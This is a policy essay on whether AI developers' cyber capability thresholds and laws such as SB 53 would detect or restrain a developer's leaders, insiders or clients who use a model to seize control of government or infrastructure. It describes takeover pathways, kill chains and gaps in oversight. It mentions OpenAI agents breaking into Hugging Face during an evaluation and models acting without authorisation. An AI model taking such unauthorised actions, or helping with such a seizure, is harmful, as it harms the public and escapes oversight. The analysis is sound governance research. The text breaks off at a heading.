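# Offensive cyber capability thresholds as a proxy for seizing control of states and infrastructure

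## Cyber thresholds and what it would mean to use them as a proxy

A cyber threshold is a level of offensive hacking ability at which an AI developer commits to putting stronger protections around a model. Developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. They wrote the thresholds mainly with outsiders in mind, namely criminals and hostile states that might misuse or steal a model. But the people who built the model and the clients they favour can also use it. It is much less clear that a cyber threshold would give warning if one of them tried to take over a government, a communications network or a power grid.

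The models concerned are frontier models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights may be able to undo the model's trained refusals, which is why developers put so much effort into preventing their theft.

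### If a model can do X, then do Y

METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had one by December 2025, and that eleven of them named hacking or malicious software as a danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy), lawmakers have since built on these documents in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

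Most frameworks are built on a simple conditional. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs the time. Its worked example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to reach the weights. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect such a capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment, since it requires little beyond testing until the capability appears.

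OpenAI applied a rule of this form to hacking in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical cyber threshold, the higher of the two in its framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to the terms that METR reproduces, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, the lower threshold. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

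Establishing the "if" requires testing, and the most informative tests are expensive. For hacking, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests giving a model to operators as skilled as those a moderately resourced state employs and challenging them to break into consenting organisations, at a level of difficulty that only the best intelligence services have managed. Developers have mostly set easier tasks. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it. Testers can also miss an ability that would appear with a different prompt, further training or better tools. The usual remedy is for developers to leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before there is proof that the model has it.

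The "then" consists of safeguards, meaning any measures a threshold triggers. Developers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask of it, limit who may use it, secure the weights, or stop work altogether. One way to limit use is trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted clients cyber capabilities that it withholds from the public. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks include safeguards on deployment and eleven include security for the weights. Nine specify conditions for halting deployment, and eight specify conditions for halting development.

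Developers can also rewrite the "then". Anthropic at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Firstpost reported that the third version of its policy, issued in February 2026, weakened that pledge. One of the people who devised the scheme with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its first goal was to make companies hurry with their protections. That goal never relied on "commitments being ironclad", because the embarrassment of falling short of a published standard would be enough. Counting on the "then" to restrain the developer itself requires considerably more of the rule than that first goal did.

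### Breaking in, and taking over

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets someone compromise the system running it. An exploit is the code or technique that turns the weakness into access. A vulnerability is called a zero-day when the people who could fix it do not know about it, so no patch exists. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading developers. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker in its thresholds.

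Using an exploit to get into a system is one stage of an intrusion, and security specialists call the full sequence a kill chain. The attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance) and picks a vulnerability. After using an exploit to get in, the attacker moves from machine to machine, acquires administrator privileges, and secures lasting access. The attacker then carries out the goal of the intrusion, which may be theft, destruction or control. Karnofsky points out that a damaging attack requires much more than a vulnerability and its exploit.

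An attacker targeting infrastructure may also have to reach operational technology, the computers that run physical systems such as power grids, water treatment plants and factories. Someone inside a utility's office network can read its email and freeze its billing, but to open a circuit breaker remotely, they must command the machines that operate it.

Seizure of control means gaining lasting command of a state's systems or infrastructure without lawful authority. It is easy to confuse with disruption because disruption can be so costly. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack, did $10 billion in damage, but the attack did not give anyone control of a government or a power grid. The Frontier Model Forum lists NotPetya among the precedents developers can use to work out their worst cases. A company that starts from that precedent will focus on damage and perhaps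 give very little thought to seizure of control.

### Who holds a model

A holder is anyone who can direct a model's full capabilities. An ordinary subscriber is not a holder, because refusals, filters and account bans prevent subscribers from using much of what the model can do.

The developer's leadership is the clearest case. The chief executive and the people around them decide what the company trains, who may run it and for what purpose, and they have a large say in what the framework requires. They do not need to release a model, since using it inside the company may serve them just as well.

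A lone insider is in a weaker position. "Insider" covers anyone with authorised access at the developer, from an engineer to the chief executive, but an engineer who acts alone has colleagues and superiors with strong reasons to intervene. A client is a company, agency or government to which the developer gives access. It becomes a holder when that access lets it use the model's full capabilities, as a generous form of trusted access might. The developer can at least in principle supervise a client, much as the leadership supervises the engineer. Nobody inside the company supervises the leadership, except perhaps a board.

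The worry about who holds these capabilities draws heavily on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. Rulers and plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that check by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

### A proxy put to a second use

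A proxy is something people measure because they expect it to indicate something else that is harder to measure. For example, police test drivers' breath for alcohol because they cannot easily measure fitness to drive. The test works well for detecting alcohol, but it misses drivers who are unfit for other reasons, such as sleepiness.

Capability thresholds are already proxies for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and notes that some industries limit it directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of the risk from an AI model are nowhere near reliable enough for such a limit. Capability is easier to evaluate, and it is a better guide to risk than the computing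 power used in training, so the paper advises companies to rely on capability for most decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes model capability as a common proxy developers use to measure risk.

Under the procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend, a capability threshold is a proxy for the risk of a particular harm. A company first decides how much risk of that harm would be too much. It then draws up a risk model, which maps the pathways to the harm, and works out the capability at which the risk would pass the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back under. Both results depend on the harm and the culprit the company started with. If it started with a novice criminal who attacks a hospital, it will arrive at one level of hacking ability and at safeguards that stop novices. That level could match the one at which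 a chief executive could subvert a ministry, but only by coincidence.

Using one threshold as a proxy for another can be reasonable. Karnofsky left several capabilities off his list because another one already on it seemed "a good proxy or early warning sign" for them. For instance, he kept the ability to automate AI research and dropped the ability to automate research in other fields. Every extra threshold requires more tests and protections. A developer that already tests for hacking would need little extra work to get warning of a seizure of states or infrastructure, provided that hacking ability also tracks that danger.

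### Four premises

The case for relying on cyber thresholds as a warning and a restraint against holders comes down to four premises:

1. Necessity: seizing control with AI requires strong offensive cyber capability.
2. Detection: tests register that capability before it suffices for a seizure.
3. Coverage: the harm and the model in question fall within the framework.
4. Restraint: the safeguards that the threshold triggers bind the holder.

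If all four are true, a holder cannot develop a model to the point where it could be used for a seizure without first crossing a cyber threshold that restricts what the holder can do. The argument holds even if hacking ability alone is not enough for a seizure. It also holds if there are false alarms, because these cost the developer money and cause delays but do not let a dangerous model go undetected.

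If seizing control does not require offensive cyber capability, a cyber threshold will miss some routes to it. A holder might gain control through persuasion, political planning, or access that a government has willingly handed over, using a model that never comes near the threshold. How much this matters depends on how many such routes exist and how hard they are, since the threshold would still cover routes that involve hacking. Abilities may also rise together, so that any model able to plan a takeover is also a formidable hacker and crosses the threshold even if the holder has no intention of hacking anything. The threshold would then still work as a warning, but filters that block exploit writing would not prevent the model from helping with planning or persuasion.

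The warning may come too late if the tests understate what the model can do, or if the developer runs them only after months of internal use. Even accurate and timely tests may rely on a threshold that is too high, if a holder who already has passwords and inside knowledge could seize control with less hacking ability than it specifies. A threshold can also be too low to distinguish between the strongest models. Astra has met OpenAI's highest cyber level, so a successor that is at least as strong will meet it too, and that result alone will not show how much closer to a seizure the successor could bring its holder.

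If a rule doesn't cover a particular harm or model, it never applies, however capable the model and however good the tests. Developers have to say which harms are severe enough to count. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion, and he admitted that it is difficult to put a figure on something like the systematic manipulation of an election. A takeover that breaks nothing poses the same difficulty. Models can also fall outside the rule, since a developer that ties its duties to public release may have no duties for a model it doesn't release.

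If restraint fails, the threshold raises an alarm that has no effect. The way the industry describes its safeguards gives some reason for concern. METR defines security for the weights as keeping out "unauthorized actors", and safeguards on deployment as preventing unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum writes of preventing users from eliciting help with harmful attacks. Such measures may well stop a lone engineer who exceeds their permissions, but a chief executive has the permissions or can grant them, and a client with trusted access has received some of them by contract. The premise of restraint may therefore be true of only some holders.

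A capability threshold can still be useful to other people when it fails to constrain the company developing the model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, governments and rival companies learned of it and could respond in ways that do not depend on OpenAI's own safeguards. That benefit is lost if the company's leadership keeps the result secret.

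## What the cyber thresholds say and which attackers they assume

Every cyber threshold describes a capability. Developers differ in whether they also specify who would use it and which systems would come under attack.

### The current wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems configured to resist attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds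 of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's High threshold covers a significant increase in existing dangers, while Critical is reserved for dangers with no ready precedent. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), first revised it in April 2025. In that revision, OpenAI stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and focused on whether a model had reached High or Critical.

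OpenAI is revising its framework again. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, announced that the company would "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already in progress. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it restated the two conditions of April 2025 almost word for word. It does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December.

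In its August announcement, OpenAI says it wants the new framework to bring together monitoring, security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended) across training and deployment. The announcement focuses mainly on models that act without authorisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has a similar emphasis, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against both misuse and misaligned models after release. The August plans do not mention the company's own leadership as a possible attacker.

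In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document with cyber levels, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI describes the older framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 repeats the older framework's Critical conditions. Tier 2 repeats its High conditions and adds one requirement, that the model give substantial uplift to "small organizations". Uplift is the extra ability that a person or group gains from using the model.

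Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it if its help with high-impact cyber attacks would add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google first published the framework in May 2024. This version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and raised the recommended security for models that reach the threshold, but didn't change the threshold's wording. Google doesn't specify an attacker or a target for cyber attacks, though its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

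Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2025 it listed cyber operations, defined as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples included finding new chains of zero-day exploits and running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds, none of which concerns hacking. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers the automation of research. The changelog mentions no cyber threshold in the four updates since the rewrite, so Anthropic probably removed the entry in February.

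Under Anthropic's policy, hacking ability alone is no longer enough for a model to cross a threshold. Anthropic may still have a cyber rule elsewhere, because it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as the one in SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum collected the wording of several other developers' thresholds. Amazon's threshold concerns uplift to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. Meta describes outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a whole corporate network that follows good security practice. Microsoft grades models in tiers, and the lowest tier covers models that can gather public information about cyber threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.

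The table compares the main thresholds. The entries for Meta and Amazon, and Anthropic's former entry, follow the Forum's quotations.

| Threshold | Capability named | Attacker assumed | Target assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example through automation | None named | Reasonably hardened systems, for automated operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting zero-days without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None in the threshold; "unilateral actors" in the rationale | Hardened systems, many of them critical; the rationale adds military and industrial systems and OpenAI's own |
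| OpenAI, Tier 2 | As for High | Small organisations | As for High |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at severe scale | None named | None named |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automated compromise from start to finish | None named | A corporate-scale network with best-practice protection |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | None named | Popular software that follows good security practice |
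| Meta, Cyber 3 | Fraud and scams at scale, with widespread economic damage | None named | Individuals and companies |
| Amazon | Material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled person | None named |
| Anthropic, 2025 entry (no longer in the policy) | Enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None named | None named |

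### Help for novices and attacks without people

The Frontier Model Forum found that the thresholds converge on two model capabilities: giving people with little hacking expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Several developers also require the model to succeed against well-protected targets.

Both ideas concern the shortage of skilled attackers. A criminal gang with two competent hackers can attack only a limited number of companies at once, and someone with no competent hackers can do very little. A model that teaches novices increases the number of capable attackers, while a model that works alone makes that number matter much less. OpenAI uses the same reasoning to justify its High threshold, because it fears that automation would increase the volume of existing attacks enough to upset the balance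 between attackers and defenders.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of the danger from a holder, because someone trying to seize control needs one coordinated operation to succeed against a fairly small number of important targets. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question whether developers' thresholds should measure the combined effect of many novices or the help a model gives a single actor attempting one very large attack.

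The wording also leaves developers considerable discretion. Several require uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but the Forum reports that there is no agreed definition of significant uplift. There is also little agreement about which security practices are best, so a network that one company considers well protected might not qualify at another.

### The skilled attackers left out

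According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers generally do not base thresholds on what highly skilled, well-resourced attackers could do with a model, even though these attackers may be capable of the greatest harm. The Forum gives the example of advanced persistent threats, which are groups, often working for a state, that break into chosen targets and stay there unnoticed for a long time.

A government client could easily belong in this category. An intelligence or military agency may already employ people who break into foreign networks. It also has money, secrecy and detailed knowledge of its own country's systems.

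A developer also has the resources, since it controls the computers on which the model runs, and it has much of the skill. The stronger security measures that Google recommends may include simulating advanced persistent threats, and Anthropic (2026) records an earlier plan to build an in-house security team with expertise in defending against them. When OpenAI assessed Astra, experts led tests in which the model attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Experts who can lead such tests could also lead real attacks if they were willing.

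A chief executive who plots in secret may not be able to count on hacking experts being willing to help. The executive would then have the resources of a large organisation but perhaps no more hacking skill than an ordinary manager. A threshold for autonomous attacks suits this case fairly well, since it marks the point at which the model can replace the experts the executive can't risk asking. A lone engineer may be in much the same position, with fewer resources.

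An agency with willing operators could start earlier. Suppose a model can map a ministry's network and pick out likely weaknesses, but only an expert can turn those weaknesses into reliable exploits. A novice using the model would get stuck, and the model could not finish an attack alone. It might fall short of both common thresholds while allowing fifty professionals to do the work of several hundred.

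*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the High threshold requires automation, although AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. It also calls High vague and Critical extremely high. The objection about automation is a little too strong, because OpenAI's wording is that a model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating operations, which leaves room for other ways of removing them. A cautious company could therefore count a large boost to human experts as High, though a company in a hurry could still wait until a model automates operations.

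OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and rated its first model Critical that September. If capabilities continue to rise at that speed, a skilled team would have months rather than years to benefit from a model before capabilities crossed the next threshold. That could be enough time for a holder who already has a plan and the people to carry it out.

The Frontier Model Forum offers two reasons for worrying less about skilled actors. They may gain less immediate value from AI, because they can already do much of what it offers, and they may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason has some force, since an intelligence agency with a stock of zero-days gains less from finding another one than a novice does. But skilled hackers are scarce even in such an agency, and a model that multiplies their labour could let it attack far more systems at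 once. The second reason is much weaker when the concern is the seizure of a state. A norm against attacking other countries' power grids has little bearing on a security service that attacks its own parliament, and anyone prepared to seize a state has already decided to break more important rules.

The way developers define added risk also tends to leave out skilled actors. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it makes possible something "net new", meaning an outcome that was not achievable with existing tools at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. A novice who uses AI to shut down a hospital network clearly meets this condition. The condition is harder to apply to a state agency that could already penetrate a ministry given enough time and staff. The agency would qualify only if AI saved it enough time and staff, or let it reach enough additional targets, for OpenAI to consider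 the outcome new.

### The capability tested and the attacker imagined

A threshold can flag a model that is useful to a skilled user even if the threshold's author never considered such a user, because what the threshold measures is separate from the threat model behind it. A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and with what help from AI. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to specify the attacker's tools, skills, resources and intentions in their threat models. Google derives its thresholds from threat models and sets them at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

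OpenAI's Critical conditions, as written, depend very little on who the attacker is. Testers can give a model some tools and a hardened system and see whether it produces a working exploit. The result is the same whether the model's later user is an extortionist or a defence minister. Meta's first two thresholds are similar. If a model can compromise a well-protected corporate network by itself, it can probably do so for its holder as well as for a thief.

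Amazon's threshold is different because the company has to judge how much the model adds to the abilities of a particular kind of attacker, a moderately skilled person. That judgement might not hold for an agency's best operators. Explaining each step of an attack could greatly help a less skilled person and be useless to an expert, but a model that sorts through millions of lines of code might help the expert more, because the expert knows which results to pursue.

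Google's threshold does not specify an attacker, but estimating "additional expected harm" requires assumptions about who is likely to attack, how often, and how well defenders would respond. Google defines misuse as the use of deployed or stolen models by "threat actors". Its glossary counts releases to employees as deployments, so a Google employee could in principle be one of these actors. However, Google has considered misuse by insiders and concluded that its baseline controls already deal with it. If Google adds little or nothing for insiders in its estimate of expected harm, the threshold could be too high for a holder, even though the wording would cover one.

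A ministry's office network may resemble the corporate network in Meta's first threshold closely enough for the test to be informative. A power station's control room is much less similar, because an attacker would need to deal with operational technology. OpenAI's Critical threshold is broader, referring to "critical systems", but a company still has to choose which systems to test. Success against browsers and operating systems is good evidence that a model can find software flaws, but weaker evidence that it could navigate the systems of an unfamiliar industrial plant.

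The assumed attacker also affects how serious a capability seems after a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when a developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it, because people will probably notice small misuse before anyone attempts something larger, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for misuse by customers, but it fails if the developer's leaders are misusing the model, because they are also the people who would have to withdraw it.

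### Where developers do consider stronger attackers

Some of the texts come closer to describing a holder than the Forum's comparison suggests. In explaining the Critical threshold, OpenAI warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" and of the hacking of military or industrial systems. A unilateral actor is someone who can proceed without anyone else's agreement, which describes a chief executive at least as well as a terrorist with a powerful model. Military and industrial systems are also plausible targets for someone who wants to take over a state or its infrastructure. If OpenAI applied this rationale to everyone it could describe, it would have to include its own leadership and its government clients.

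OpenAI does not define the phrase, and the rest of the rationale suggests a different reading. The same sentence lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets, which makes the company a potential victim. When OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra, it named two dangers: malicious actors using the model to attack hardened systems, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. A malicious executive would technically fall under the first. But OpenAI's protections against malicious actors consisted largely of refusals, filters and closer scrutiny of high-risk accounts, all of which are designed for attackers who are customers.

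OpenAI's definition of the risk from cyber offence includes both lowering barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the potential impact of offensive operations. The second part could apply to an expert agency, which needs no help with barriers to entry but could use a model to increase the impact of its operations. Only Tier 2 narrows this scope, by specifying small organisations, while Tier 3 has no such restriction.

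Google mentions well-resourced states in its cyber security reasoning as parties that might want a model that greatly assists cyber attacks. It recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It judges that stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much to be justified, since automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. Google thus treats the state as an outsider trying to obtain the weights, though a state given access by contract would not need to steal them.

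The most explicit description of an attacker comes from Anthropic, in a part of its policy that does not concern hacking tests. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. For now, it will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates the field's progress. A model that met neither condition would not cross the threshold, even if it could break into every ministry in a capital.

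## Which harms count as severe, and whether a bloodless seizure does

A developer uses its definition of severe harm to decide which cyber capabilities to track and where to set the thresholds. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer uses the same definition to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm far enough. Under OpenAI's procedure, staff identify the plausible ways that harm could come about in a particular deployment and choose safeguards for each. A model might therefore reach Critical on its hacking ability alone, but if OpenAI did not regard a seizure of control as severe harm, it could still choose safeguards without considering one.

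### Company definitions

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It acknowledges that this is a high bar, and explains that it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI sets thresholds only for what it calls Tracked Categories. To join them, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

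1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model within the area leads to harm above the bar.
4. Net new: the tools of about 2021 could not have brought about the same outcome.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

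Hacking is already a Tracked Category, so the cyber thresholds exist whether or not a seizure meets the criteria. But the criteria are the best available guide to how OpenAI would judge a seizure as a separate risk.

Google does not define the "severe scale" of harm in its cyber threshold or attach a number to it. In April 2026 it introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, again without giving a number that separates the two. None of these lower thresholds is about hacking.

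Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It intends the term's plain meaning and gives no threshold in deaths or dollars.

### Legal definitions

California's SB 53 is more precise. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage to property or loss of it exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

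- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- evades the control of its developer or user;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarises the last item as "autonomous criminal activity".

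New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. It too covered crimes by a model only if no person meaningfully intervened. The legislature and the governor later agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists "cyber offence" among its systemic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the Code. The document describes the cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. Its general definition of systemic risk mentions 50 deaths and $1 billion, but only as examples of what the definition includes.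 For legal purposes, OpenAI therefore counts harms more than a hundred times smaller in dollars than those in its *Preparedness Framework*.

### A telephone network and a payment system

Suppose a holder uses a model to break into a country's telephone network and the system through which the government pays salaries, pensions and suppliers. The holder gains administrator privileges and several hidden ways back in. It could now listen to any call, cut off any number or stop any payment, but for now it leaves everything running and nobody gets hurt. The holder has still seized control, because its power over these systems is lasting and no law authorises it.

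| Definition | Minimum harm | Does it cover this case? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if OpenAI counts what the holder might do later |
| Google | "Severe scale", with no number | Yes, if Google treats political control as a severe harm |
| Anthropic | Destabilisation of global systems, or something comparable | Perhaps for a major power, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold |
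| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Probably not, especially if people direct the attack |
| EU Code, cyber offence | A large-scale, sophisticated attack, with no number | Yes, on an ordinary reading |

The EU's definition fits a bloodless seizure best because it describes the attack without specifying how much harm it must cause. A national telephone network is a critical system even if no one loses service. A developer could object that one quiet intrusion into two systems is not "large-scale", but that would be a strained reading when the systems serve a whole country.

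Google's use of the phrase "severe scale" elsewhere in its framework gives some support to counting a bloodless seizure as severe. The framework also has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with added harm "at severe scale". Google evidently accepts that severe harm can result from influence over people as well as from explosions and blackouts. It would be odd to count influence over voters but not control of their telephones, though the framework doesn't require Google to be consistent.

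Under Anthropic's policy, whether a bloodless seizure counts as severe depends largely on the country. Someone who secretly controlled the payments of a government whose currency is used worldwide would threaten a global system, but the same seizure in a small state probably would not. Even in the larger case, a sceptic could argue that nothing has been destabilised while the payments continue. The policy does take political harm seriously in its threshold for automated research, which refers to "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" that need not kill anyone.

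California's definition presents two obstacles, and the first is the amount of damage. The statute includes intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that the state has lost something worth more than $1 billion. But the state still owns and uses the payment system, and in the test case the holder diverts no money from it. Theft would be much easier to count. If the system paid out $400 billion a year and the holder diverted 1 percent, the loss would be $4 billion, well above California's floor and far below OpenAI's.

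A fall in the telephone company's share price after discovery would not count as damage, because legislators added an exemption for loss of equity value, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. An earlier draft, according to the Assembly's summary, counted damage to "rights in money or property". That wording might have supported an argument that the power to block a pension damages the pensioner's right to it, even before anyone uses the power.

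Human direction is the greater obstacle to applying the law. The clause on cyberattacks does not apply when an agency's team picks the targets and approves each step, because the team is supervising the model. It might apply when an executive types in a broad goal and lets the model work unsupervised. The clause on evading control does not apply in either case, because the model is doing what its user wants.

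The same gaps affect incident reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Two of the four kinds of incident involve death or bodily injury, and a third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A seizure by an obedient model, without casualties or large property losses, would probably fit none of these categories.

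### Lawful activity of the federal government

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, however many people that activity might harm. A developer that supplies a model to a federal agency for lawful operations against foreign networks may therefore leave those operations out of the risk assessments the law requires.

The exclusion does not cover foreign governments or US state agencies. It also does not cover unlawful activity, and a seizure of control is unlawful by definition. If officials at a federal agency used their access to take over the country's telephone network without authority, the developer could not rely on the exclusion to ignore the risk. The seizure would still have to meet the rest of the definition, which the test case probably does not.

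However, a developer has to assess the risk before anyone knows how a court would rule. Suppose the president orders an agency to take charge of the telephone networks in an emergency, and opponents challenge the order. Until a court strikes the order down, the developer can reasonably argue that the agency's work is lawful. If the programme is secret, there may never be a court case. A client with its own lawyers and the power to issue orders can benefit from this uncertainty much more easily than a lone insider. A cautious developer could assess such uses anyway, since the exclusion limits only what it must do by law.

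### Permanence and cost as substitutes for a death toll

One argument for counting a bloodless seizure as severe is that the victims may be unable to undo it. A holder who controls the telephone network can listen to the officials trying to remove it, and a holder who controls the payment system can stop their salaries. By the time the government discovers the intrusion, it may have no feasible way to regain control. This closely matches the second half of OpenAI's fifth criterion, but a risk must also meet the third criterion, severity. Under OpenAI's definition, a permanent loss that kills nobody and costs little is not severe.

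A second argument is that the economic damage would be vast. OpenAI's definition supports this argument because "economic damage" is broader than property damage and need not come from a single incident. The government might have to replace equipment across the country, and investors might leave. But these costs would mostly arise after the seizure was discovered, and they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars only in a large economy or on pessimistic assumptions. The money passing through the payment system may well exceed that amount, but it is not damage as long as it reaches the right people.

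A stronger version of the argument treats the seizure as a source of later harm. OpenAI's framework concerns risks of severe harm, and whoever has seized control can now cause such harm at any time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they will eventually halt payments and emergency calls, doing $300 billion of damage. That much damage is above OpenAI's bar, and a 10 percent risk of it is far too high to ignore.

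OpenAI already reasons this way about other capabilities. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", and it does not try to estimate how many people would die. It also worries that a model with High cyber capability could evade monitoring and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. In both cases, OpenAI counts the loss of a means of preventing harm. A government that loses control of its communications and payments suffers a similar loss.

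Even on this reading, OpenAI would count a seizure only to the extent that it is likely to lead to physical or financial damage, so a clumsy seizure that led to riots would rank as more severe than one that everyone obeyed. A holder whose threats succeed never has to carry them out. If members of parliament vote as the holder wishes because they know it can cut off their phones and pay, the country has lost its self-government, but the measured damage is close to zero.

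The numerical definitions therefore cover only the harm that might follow a seizure, not the seizure itself. A developer could justify protecting against seizures under OpenAI's text, but could also cite the literal wording to justify not doing so. At OpenAI, the choice rests partly with a group of company leaders that reviews and approves the threat models, which is a weak arrangement if those leaders are the ones who might seize control.

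### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

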